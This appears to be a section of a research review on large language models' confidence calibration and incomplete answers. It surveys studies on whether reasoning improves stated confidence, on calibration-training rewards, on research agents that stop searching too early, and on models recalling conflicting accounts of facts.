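Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using 11 commercial and open models and six question sets. Averaged across all models and question sets, stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The most informative set is LifeEval, which the researchers designed. Given a person's sex and current age, the model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could check each stated probability directly against the actual probability from US life tables.

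The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, although their predictions were only slightly better. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, since the chat models include a Llama model with only eight billion parameters. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also had a lower ECE than the closely related chat model DeepSeek-V3, at 0.031 compared with 0.124.

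LifeEval also shows that overconfidence can depend on difficulty. When a prediction had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose less than the actual probability did, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same "hard-easy effect" in people.

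The effect could explain part of the overconfidence in MuSoBench. If recall drops sharply as solution sets grow but stated confidence drops only a little, the gap between them widens. This can happen even if a model has no particular difficulty noticing omissions, because it only has to adjust its confidence too little, as it does when predicting lifespans.

### Evidence that reasoning hurts

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) directly varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason, using thinking budgets between 0 and 24,576 tokens. The model was shown 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, whose scientists label such statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The labels were hidden, and the model had to guess them.

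Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. To measure overconfidence, the researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the scientists'. The model's average exceeded the scientists' by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second task, classifying the strength of the evidence that various substances cause cancer, the gap grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

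These figures are the model's estimates of how certain the scientists were. The model never stated its confidence in those estimates. It could have chosen "very high" while unsure that this was the right label, and the study would have counted that as overconfidence. Later work has nonetheless cited the result as evidence about models' self-assessment. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), for example, summarises it as accuracy falling sharply while confidence remained high. The study does show that extra reasoning can make a model worse at a judgement task, but that is a different problem from misjudging its own answers.

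In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, then used a follow-up prompt to ask how confident it was in its own answer, from 0 to 1. The question prompts called for no reasoning, a brief explanation, a step-by-step solution, or a thorough solution with several approaches and checks. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a brief explanation, and 0.015 with thorough reasoning.

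They explain the rise in confidence with a model of "hypothesis lock-in", which resembles Guan and colleagues' cognitive-rigidity hypothesis. The language model adopts a first hypothesis, and each later sentence is more likely to support it than to contradict it. Confidence then grows as the reasoning gets longer, but the correctness of the answer doesn't change.

The reported ECEs can't be correct under the paper's own formula, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. The paper reports that gap as 0.493 without reasoning and 0.245 with thorough reasoning, so the true ECEs must be at least that large. If the gaps are right, the model was most overconfident with no reasoning and least overconfident with the most reasoning. Average confidence rose slightly, from about 95% to 98%, while accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. The gain in accuracy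 also conflicts with lock-in, since the model must often have abandoned a wrong first idea. Only 42% of the responses were usable, so any comparison between the prompts is uncertain.

In *Beyond Calibration* (October 2026), Kale tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic puzzles. Kale first asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem, telling it not to attempt the problem yet. The model then solved the problem step by step. Finally, Kale showed the model the problem and its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

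| Model and task | ECE before solving | ECE after solving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Claude's result on logic is the exception. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before solving, its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 77% of the time, and this fell to 70% afterwards. Kale suggests that a long explanation can create false certainty.

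The output limit may be another cause. Kale capped responses at 450 tokens, which is short for a puzzle that requires several deductions. Some of Claude's solutions may have ended before reaching an answer, in which case the model was rating an unfinished solution. The cap also limited the experiment to short chains of thought, so it provides little evidence about the long ones that reasoning models write.

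Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. The model's confidence was highest when it had invented a fact or misused a theorem, at 84% before answering and 76% after, and lowest when it had simply reasoned badly. An incomplete search is closer to bad reasoning than to an invented fact, but none of these problems asked for a list, so the result may not apply to incomplete searches.

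### How much of the disagreement is real

The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lacombe and colleagues measured guesses about other people's confidence, and the most reliable figures from Hiremath and Hiremath favour reasoning. The remaining evidence against reasoning is one model's result on one set of puzzles. The type of task can't explain that result, because GPT-5.4's calibration improved greatly on the same puzzles. The wording of the confidence question can't explain it either, because it was the same for both models.

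The comparisons also differ. Yoon and colleagues compared answers written with and without long reasoning, whereas Kale compared a forecast made before any work with a later verdict. The forecast can only reflect how often the model solves problems of that kind, but the verdict can draw on a particular solution and be misled by a mistake that makes a wrong answer look convincing.

These studies suggest that some reasoning usually makes a model's stated confidence more accurate, particularly when the model seriously considers alternatives. None of them shows that calibration improves further when a model is forced to reason for longer than it normally would. MuSoBench also found that long reasoning chains lowered calibration error. In its reflection experiment, confidence fell as the model had more rounds to find missing solutions, which suggests that considering alternatives can also reduce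 confidence in a list of solutions.

### Token probabilities and agreement between samples

Researchers can measure how sure a model is by asking it to state its confidence, by reading the probability it gave to the words of its answer, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that reasoning can make word probabilities a worse measure and agreement between answers a better one.

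The tested models answer questions about images. The main score shows how well a confidence measure ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. It does not depend on whether the confidence values are too high overall, so it measures a different property from ECE. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, when prompted to reason step by step, and in a version trained to reason.

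| Question set and measure | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics, token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Visual mathematics, agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| General knowledge, token probability | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| General knowledge, agreement | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Pet breeds, token probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Pet breeds, agreement | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

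Token probability lost most of its value for judging answers because the reasoning had already stated the answer. In one example, a model had to measure an object that was two inches long. It concluded in its reasoning that the object was three inches long, which made "3" easy to predict. The high probability reflected agreement with the reasoning and would have been just as high if the reasoning had been correct.

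Welch and colleagues tested this by hiding every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculating the probability of that answer. On the general-knowledge questions where the reasoning had mentioned the answer, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 scored without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. The answers did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the confidence measure.

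Agreement between samples avoids this problem because each sample has its own reasoning, so if the model is unsure, different samples may reach different answers. Agreement was less useful for identifying pet breeds, where reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy.

The results were mixed when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the measure. On visual mathematics, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 with prompted reasoning but fell to 0.29 in the model trained to reason. Whether a study finds that reasoning helps or hurts can therefore depend on which measure it uses and how it gets the model to reason.

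This also weakens one argument for using stated confidence in MuSoBench. Guan and colleagues cited evidence that stated confidence follows a model's internal probabilities. But after a long chain of thought, those probabilities may reflect only that the answer matches the reasoning. Agreement between runs would not be a safe substitute for stated confidence when the answer is a list, because runs that all stop at the same place produce the same incomplete list.

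### When any one of several answers will do

Agreement between replies can also understate a model's accuracy when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a headache drug available without a prescription. Out of 20 replies, six are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and two are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but only 30% of its replies agree with the answer "acetaminophen".

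To study this systematically, they built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two dates, and widening the dates adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge required. They tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on chat models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

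| Correct answers available | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

As the number of correct answers grew, accuracy rose because the model had more ways to be right, but agreement among its replies fell because the correct ones were spread over more answers. With agreement as the measure of confidence, the model went from 3 points overconfident to 26 points underconfident. Agreement fell almost three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model could give more of the correct answers and alternated between them.

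This result is compatible with the apparently opposite finding in MuSoBench, where models were overconfident on problems with many solutions, because the two tasks define success differently. Suppose a model that is asked for one solution to the ten-number puzzle gives the five correct subsets with probabilities of 45%, 20%, 15%, 5% and 5%, and a wrong subset the remaining 10% of the time. It is right 90% of the time, but its most common answer appears in only 45% of its replies, so agreement understates its accuracy by 45 percentage points. Now suppose the same model is asked for every solution, lists its three most common answers and reports 95% confidence. Its recall is 60%, so it is overconfident by 35 points.

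When a problem has more solutions, it is easier to find one but harder to find them all. The row for stated confidence, the measure MuSoBench uses, shows that confidence was far too high throughout and hardly changed as the number of correct answers grew. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 47 points to 31, but only because accuracy rose. If confidence in a full list were equally steady, the gap would grow as recall fell. Both patterns can come from a model whose confidence takes little account of how many answers exist.

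Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of a model's different answers, so that acetaminophen and ibuprofen support each other. On the full mixture of questions, this sum ranked right answers above wrong ones 76.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for agreement. It is a sensible estimate of whether a single reply will be correct, but like the set confidence that Puri and colleagues trained, it does not indicate how many correct answers are missing.

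### Training models to state better confidence

Developers can also train calibration directly by rewarding a model for accurate confidence figures. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to give one figure before it reasons and another after it answers, and they score the two against different targets. If the first figure is *p*₁ and the second is *p*₂, the rewards are

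$$1-(p_1-s)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(p_2-c)^2,$$

where *s* is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and *c* is 1 if this particular answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For example, if six of eight attempts succeed, the first figure should be 75% in all eight. The second should be close to 100% in the six successful attempts and close to zero in the other two.

On a set of mathematics problems, this method gave a seven-billion-parameter model an expected calibration error (ECE) 52.5% lower than the best method that used only one confidence figure. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the most accurate method. It also had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA, which were unlike its training problems.

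Such training can stall if a model almost never expresses doubt. The study of confidence priors by Wang, Luo and colleagues examined three small models, including the Qwen3-8B model used in MuSoBench. Fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. During reinforcement learning, if the model states confidence level *i* with probability *π*ᵢ, the average reward *J* changes with that level's score *η*ᵢ at the rate

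$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for stating that level. A figure of 30% might earn an excellent reward, but if the model states it once in 1,000 responses, training barely reinforces it. Rare solutions are hard to recover during RLVR for much the same reason.

Qwen3-8B still showed the hard-easy effect after training with a standard calibration reward, even though the training was meant to prevent it. Its success rate dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

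To correct this, Wang, Luo and colleagues add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, a correct response gets 70% and a wrong one 20%. They then select equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, so that the training data includes low figures as well as high ones. The model learns reasoning only from the correct responses but learns confidence figures from all of them. Adding this stage improved calibration across 16 benchmarks with each of five reinforcement-learning methods.

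Neither CALIBER nor CalibSFT targets completeness. Both rely on an automatic check of a single answer, so a model that offers {14, 48} as one solution to the ten-number puzzle should learn to report nearly 100% confidence. If it applied the same training to lists, it could become better at judging whether each entry is correct without getting better at judging whether any solutions are missing.

The same kind of reward could be adapted by replacing *c* with recall. A model would then get the highest average reward by stating the share of solutions it could be expected to have found. Programs like the one behind MuSoBench could supply the true recall for any number of training puzzles. The reward would also have to include recall itself, because a model that returned an empty list with zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Finlay and colleagues keep a separate reward for correct answers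 so that a model can't do equally well by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

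## Incomplete lists from research agents and from memory

A program can search a subset-sum puzzle until no branches remain, but a research agent (a model that repeatedly searches and reads before it replies) has no such end point. Nobody can list in advance every web page that might hold part of an answer, so the agent has to judge when further searching would find nothing new.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 prompts in 17 fields, some with a single answer and others with a set of answers. One task is to list every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Reviewers researched the questions without seeing the reference answers, and the team removed ambiguous prompts.

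The agent has to distinguish between something it hasn't found yet and something that doesn't exist. In the ten-number puzzle, arithmetic shows that a branch has no solutions. On the web, an empty result may mean that there is nothing to find, that the query was poor, or that the source was out of reach. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that supposedly held all the data, wrote that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent came across the same data, went on to other sources, and found part of the answer.

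### Omissions and additions

One question in the dataset, which is on Hugging Face, is about the ACT, a US college entrance test. It asks which states had at least 50% participation and an average score of at least 20 in 2023, and what share of their students met the science benchmark. The reference answer is Minnesota and South Dakota, with 41% in each.

An agent that gives exactly those two entries is "fully correct". If it gives only Minnesota, it is "partially correct", whether or not it also includes a wrong state. If it gives both and adds Utah, it is "correct with extraneous answers". If it gives neither, it is "fully incorrect". These are some of the results from January 2026:

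| System | Fully correct | Partially correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09% | 13.7% | 10.30% | 9.95% | 81.90% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 12.6% | 8.12% | 14.13% | 78.98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.56% | 20.8% | 9.89% | 12.78% | 76.86% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 23.9% | 11.74% | 20.09% | 66.45% |

The paper does not report the partially correct shares, which are what remains after subtracting the other three classes. All ten systems tested omitted some answers more often than they gave a complete list with extra answers. The omission rate must be higher on questions that ask for a list, because a response to a single-answer question can't be partially correct.

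Scores rose quickly after January. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June 2026 review of Anthropic's results by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists 94.2% for Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page gives an F1 of 95.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot did not disclose the software that ran the model, so this score is only loosely comparable with those from January.

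An agent with a high F1 can still return incomplete lists. In January, the Gemini agent's imperfect answers lost about 53 points of F1 on average. If Kimi K3's imperfect answers lost as much, about 9% of its answers would be imperfect, though we can't tell from the score alone whether they left out correct items or included wrong ones.

### When a doubtful answer is worth adding

An agent can avoid omissions by including entries it doubts. Gupta and colleagues call this hedging and give the example of naming both Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. They write that F1 strictly penalises agents that raise recall by guessing, but the formula is more lenient than that. If a list has *s* entries, *c* of them correct, and the reference has *g*, then

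$$F_1=\frac{2c}{s+g}.$$

Adding an entry that has probability *p* of being correct changes the expected score to 2(*c* + *p*)/(*s* + *g* + 1). This is an improvement whenever

$$p>\frac{c}{s+g}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

Suppose an agent has found six of ten answers and made no errors, so its F1 is 75%. Adding any entry with more than a 37.5% chance of being right would raise its expected F1. An agent maximizing F1 would therefore add some entries that were more likely wrong than right. The fully correct rate penalizes a wrong entry only when the list would otherwise have been complete.

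Some answers graded as extraneous may also be correct. If a reference list contains only nine of ten true answers, an agent that finds all ten is labeled "correct with extraneous answers", while one that finds only the listed nine is labeled "fully correct". The reviewers' checks make this less likely, but web pages also change after the researchers finalize the reference answers. Number puzzles avoid both problems because a backtracking program can find every solution and the solutions don't change.

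DeepSearchQA scores only final answers, so it can't show why an agent stopped. For example, the paper gives a filtering error as an example of a "stopping criterion failure". The task was to list the botanists with papers in a particular library who had never held a certain professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the botanists but failed to remove those who had held it, a mistake it could have made however long it searched.

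### Making an agent continue

A direct test of early stopping is to make an agent continue after it stops on its own. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) did this with questions that require several linked facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, an agent must first find out who directed the film.

The method writes out each required fact as a claim. After every search, a small trained model labels each claim as matched, partly matched or unsupported by the text found so far. The evidence passes the coverage test when every claim has a match. The agents used Qwen2.5 models with three or seven billion parameters. They could search up to eight times in a small pool of paragraphs that always contained the necessary evidence.

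The seven-billion-parameter agent usually stopped before its evidence passed the test. Roh and Han reran those questions and made the agent keep searching until its evidence passed or the agent reached the limit. The last two columns show how accuracy changed over all questions, first with claims from the datasets' annotations and then with claims a model wrote from the question alone.

| Dataset | Stopped before passing | Gain, annotated claims | Gain, generated claims |
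|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51% | 8.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64% | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |
| MuSiQue | 79% | 4.3 points | 3.6 points |

On the HotpotQA questions where the agent had stopped early, continuing until the coverage test was met raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using all eight searches gave 31.1%, so most of the gain came from searching longer, and little came from using the test to choose when to stop. This is more direct evidence of premature stopping than MuSoBench provides.

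Failing the test did not always mean that the agent had stopped too soon. On HotpotQA, 43% of the questions still failed after the extra searches. Accuracy rose by only 2.7 points on those questions, compared with 26.2 points on the questions that passed after them. The difference fits the explanation that missing evidence caused the errors, although questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer.

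The smaller agent had the opposite problem of searching too long. It reached its search limit on 78% to 88% of questions, often after it already had the evidence. Premature stopping therefore varies among search agents, even when their models come from the same family and use the same search procedure.

A coverage test is also harder to use when the evidence may be missing. When Roh and Han replaced the small pool with all of Wikipedia in a pilot with the smaller agent, the share of HotpotQA questions that passed fell from 67.6% to 6.4%. An agent told to continue until it passed would have reached its limit on almost every question. The test also needs a list of required facts in advance, which is available for a question about a film director but not for a request to find every country or clinical trial of some kind.

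### Answers without enough evidence

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured how often agents answered without good evidence. Their benchmark, SeekBench, classifies the results of each search by whether they are clear and whether they are sufficient. They checked GPT-4.1-mini's labels against those of human experts, then used the model to label 28,493 runs on seven question sets.

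The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model answered without obtaining clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of runs. Agents trained with reinforcement learning did so in 35.3% of runs. These agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with such evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it.

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for agents that write software documentation, cites SeekBench for a much higher figure, that trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of runs. That figure comes from an appendix on the timing of answers. It must count something different from SeekBench's main results, where the highest rate for any one trained agent is 46.1%, but SeekBench doesn't reconcile the two. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because SeekBench defines exactly what it counts.

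Even that figure depends on a debatable test, because the labelling prompt is about whether the results answer the agent's latest search query, which may cover only part of the original question. An agent that found good evidence about a film's director but guessed the director's birthplace could escape the overconfident label, while an agent that reached a sound answer by combining partial evidence from several searches could receive it.

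The comparison is relevant to the idea that rewarding one correct answer teaches a model to stop early. Agents trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer premature answers, but they also had more runs in which they found good evidence and never answered (8.5% compared with 3.0%). All the questions had a single answer, so the agents never had to decide whether a list was complete.

### Searching for too long in the wrong place

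Newer agents often search for a long time and still miss what they need. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, examined six agents on 830 difficult questions. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and people had marked which ones contained the answer. The researchers could therefore tell whether an agent had failed to find the evidence or had found it and still answered wrongly.

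In five of the six agents, most errors (52% to 64%) occurred because the agent never found a document with the answer. These agents had not given up quickly, since in all six, runs that ended in a wrong answer contained 1.9 to 2.9 times as many searches as runs that ended in a right one. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of all searches produced no new evidence. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, compared with 33 for the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b.

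Telling the agents to continue would probably not fix most of these errors, because they needed different queries, just as a model that has wrongly closed a branch needs to reopen it. One question described a US state through several clues, including that it borders a region of a neighbouring country, and asked for its state bird. GLM 5.1 misread the border clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the other clues and named a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked candidate states one by one and correctly reached Idaho with almost the same number of searches, 37 against 38.

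GLM 5.1's run resembles the early commitment to one line of search that Guan and colleagues propose as the cause of incomplete lists. But on another question, GLM 5.1 committed early to one clue and solved it in 19 rounds, while Kimi K2.6 tried new guesses for 90 rounds and failed.

*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven agents and three collections of documents. The share of relevant documents that the agents had found levelled off early, and later searches increasingly returned documents they had already seen. In one run, the answer was available after eight rounds, but the agent did not give it until round 23.

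One controller tracks how many of the question's criteria the agent has satisfied and what share of each search's results is new. It can let the agent continue, redirect it, or stop it. On the same set of 830 questions, adding the controller reduced searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy by an average of 3%. Repeated results alone would not be a safe signal to stop, because the agent may have found everything or may just be searching in the same place. Estimates based on the overlap between runs have the same ambiguity.

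These results don't show that agents would search as persistently for a complete list. An agent looking for one answer has an obvious reason to continue until it finds one. An agent compiling a list already has something to return after finding three items, and its results contain no evidence that a fourth exists.

### Stopping at the first suitable page

Documentation work is closer to a find-all task, because one change to a program can affect several pages. Liu, Silva and colleagues gave seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, a project's files and either a change to the program or a reported gap in its documentation, and asked for any necessary updates. They examined 1,267 sets of edits and the agents' work behind them. In 30.1%, the agent found one reasonable page to edit and did not go on to check others that the change affected.

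A project has a finite set of files that an agent can search with ordinary commands, so unreachable sources can't explain most of these omissions. Unusually short runs don't explain them either, since the researchers found no clear link between the cause of a failure and the length of the run. Some agents stopped looking for pages early and then spent a long time drafting, so total effort is a poor measure of how thoroughly an agent searched.

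Some agents also confused "not found" with "does not exist," even though they could search everything. They searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose. Sometimes the missing page was the gap they were supposed to fill.

The evidence is less direct than a forced-continuation experiment would provide. The researchers identified the causes by interpreting the agents' records, and one set of edits could have several causes. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

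### Several accounts of one fact

A model can also give an incomplete answer when it answers from memory. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recall conflicting accounts of obscure facts without documents or search tools. Their benchmark has 1,094 questions, each with two documented answers. For example, some sources report that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others give 27 August.

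An answer shows complete recall if it gives both accounts and nothing incorrect, and partial recall if it gives only one. It fails if it gives neither or includes a wrong answer. These are the results for some of the 32 models:

| Model | Both accounts | One account | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
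| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |

Kimi K3 almost always gave at least one of the two accounts, so it would have scored about 98% on a test that accepted either date. Its recall was about 75% when an answer with only one account counted as half complete.

Some partial answers may have been deliberate. The sample question asks "What birth date was reported for Mother Teresa?", and one date is a natural reply unless the accompanying instructions ask for every account. A model that gives only 26 August may know the other date and consider it wrong, since she was born on only one day. But if two subsets sum to 62, both are correct, so a model has no such reason to leave one out.

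A model may also never have learned the second account. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public collection supported each side of a disagreement. Models gave both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one, which is consistent with models omitting accounts they never learned. However, the collection only approximates the models' training data, which developers rarely disclose. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts. In a number puzzle, by contrast, the prompt contains everything needed to find the missing solutions.

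Pan and colleagues compared models' answers with reasoning on and off, or set to low where they couldn't turn it off. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete recall by 14.0 percentage points and gpt-oss-120b's by 12.9. These two models must have left out many second accounts that they could recall when they reasoned more. In the Qwen3.5 family, models with at least nine billion parameters gained only 0.7 to 4.4 points.

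Complete recall fell by 0.6 and 0.4 points with reasoning for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Pan and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can lead small models to leave out the less familiar account, but these drops are only about seven and four questions out of 1,094 and could easily be due to chance. They also give two examples in which a model reported both accounts when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it treated one as the consensus and dropped the other. Reasoning can therefore remove a correct entry from an answer, though two examples don't show that this happens often.
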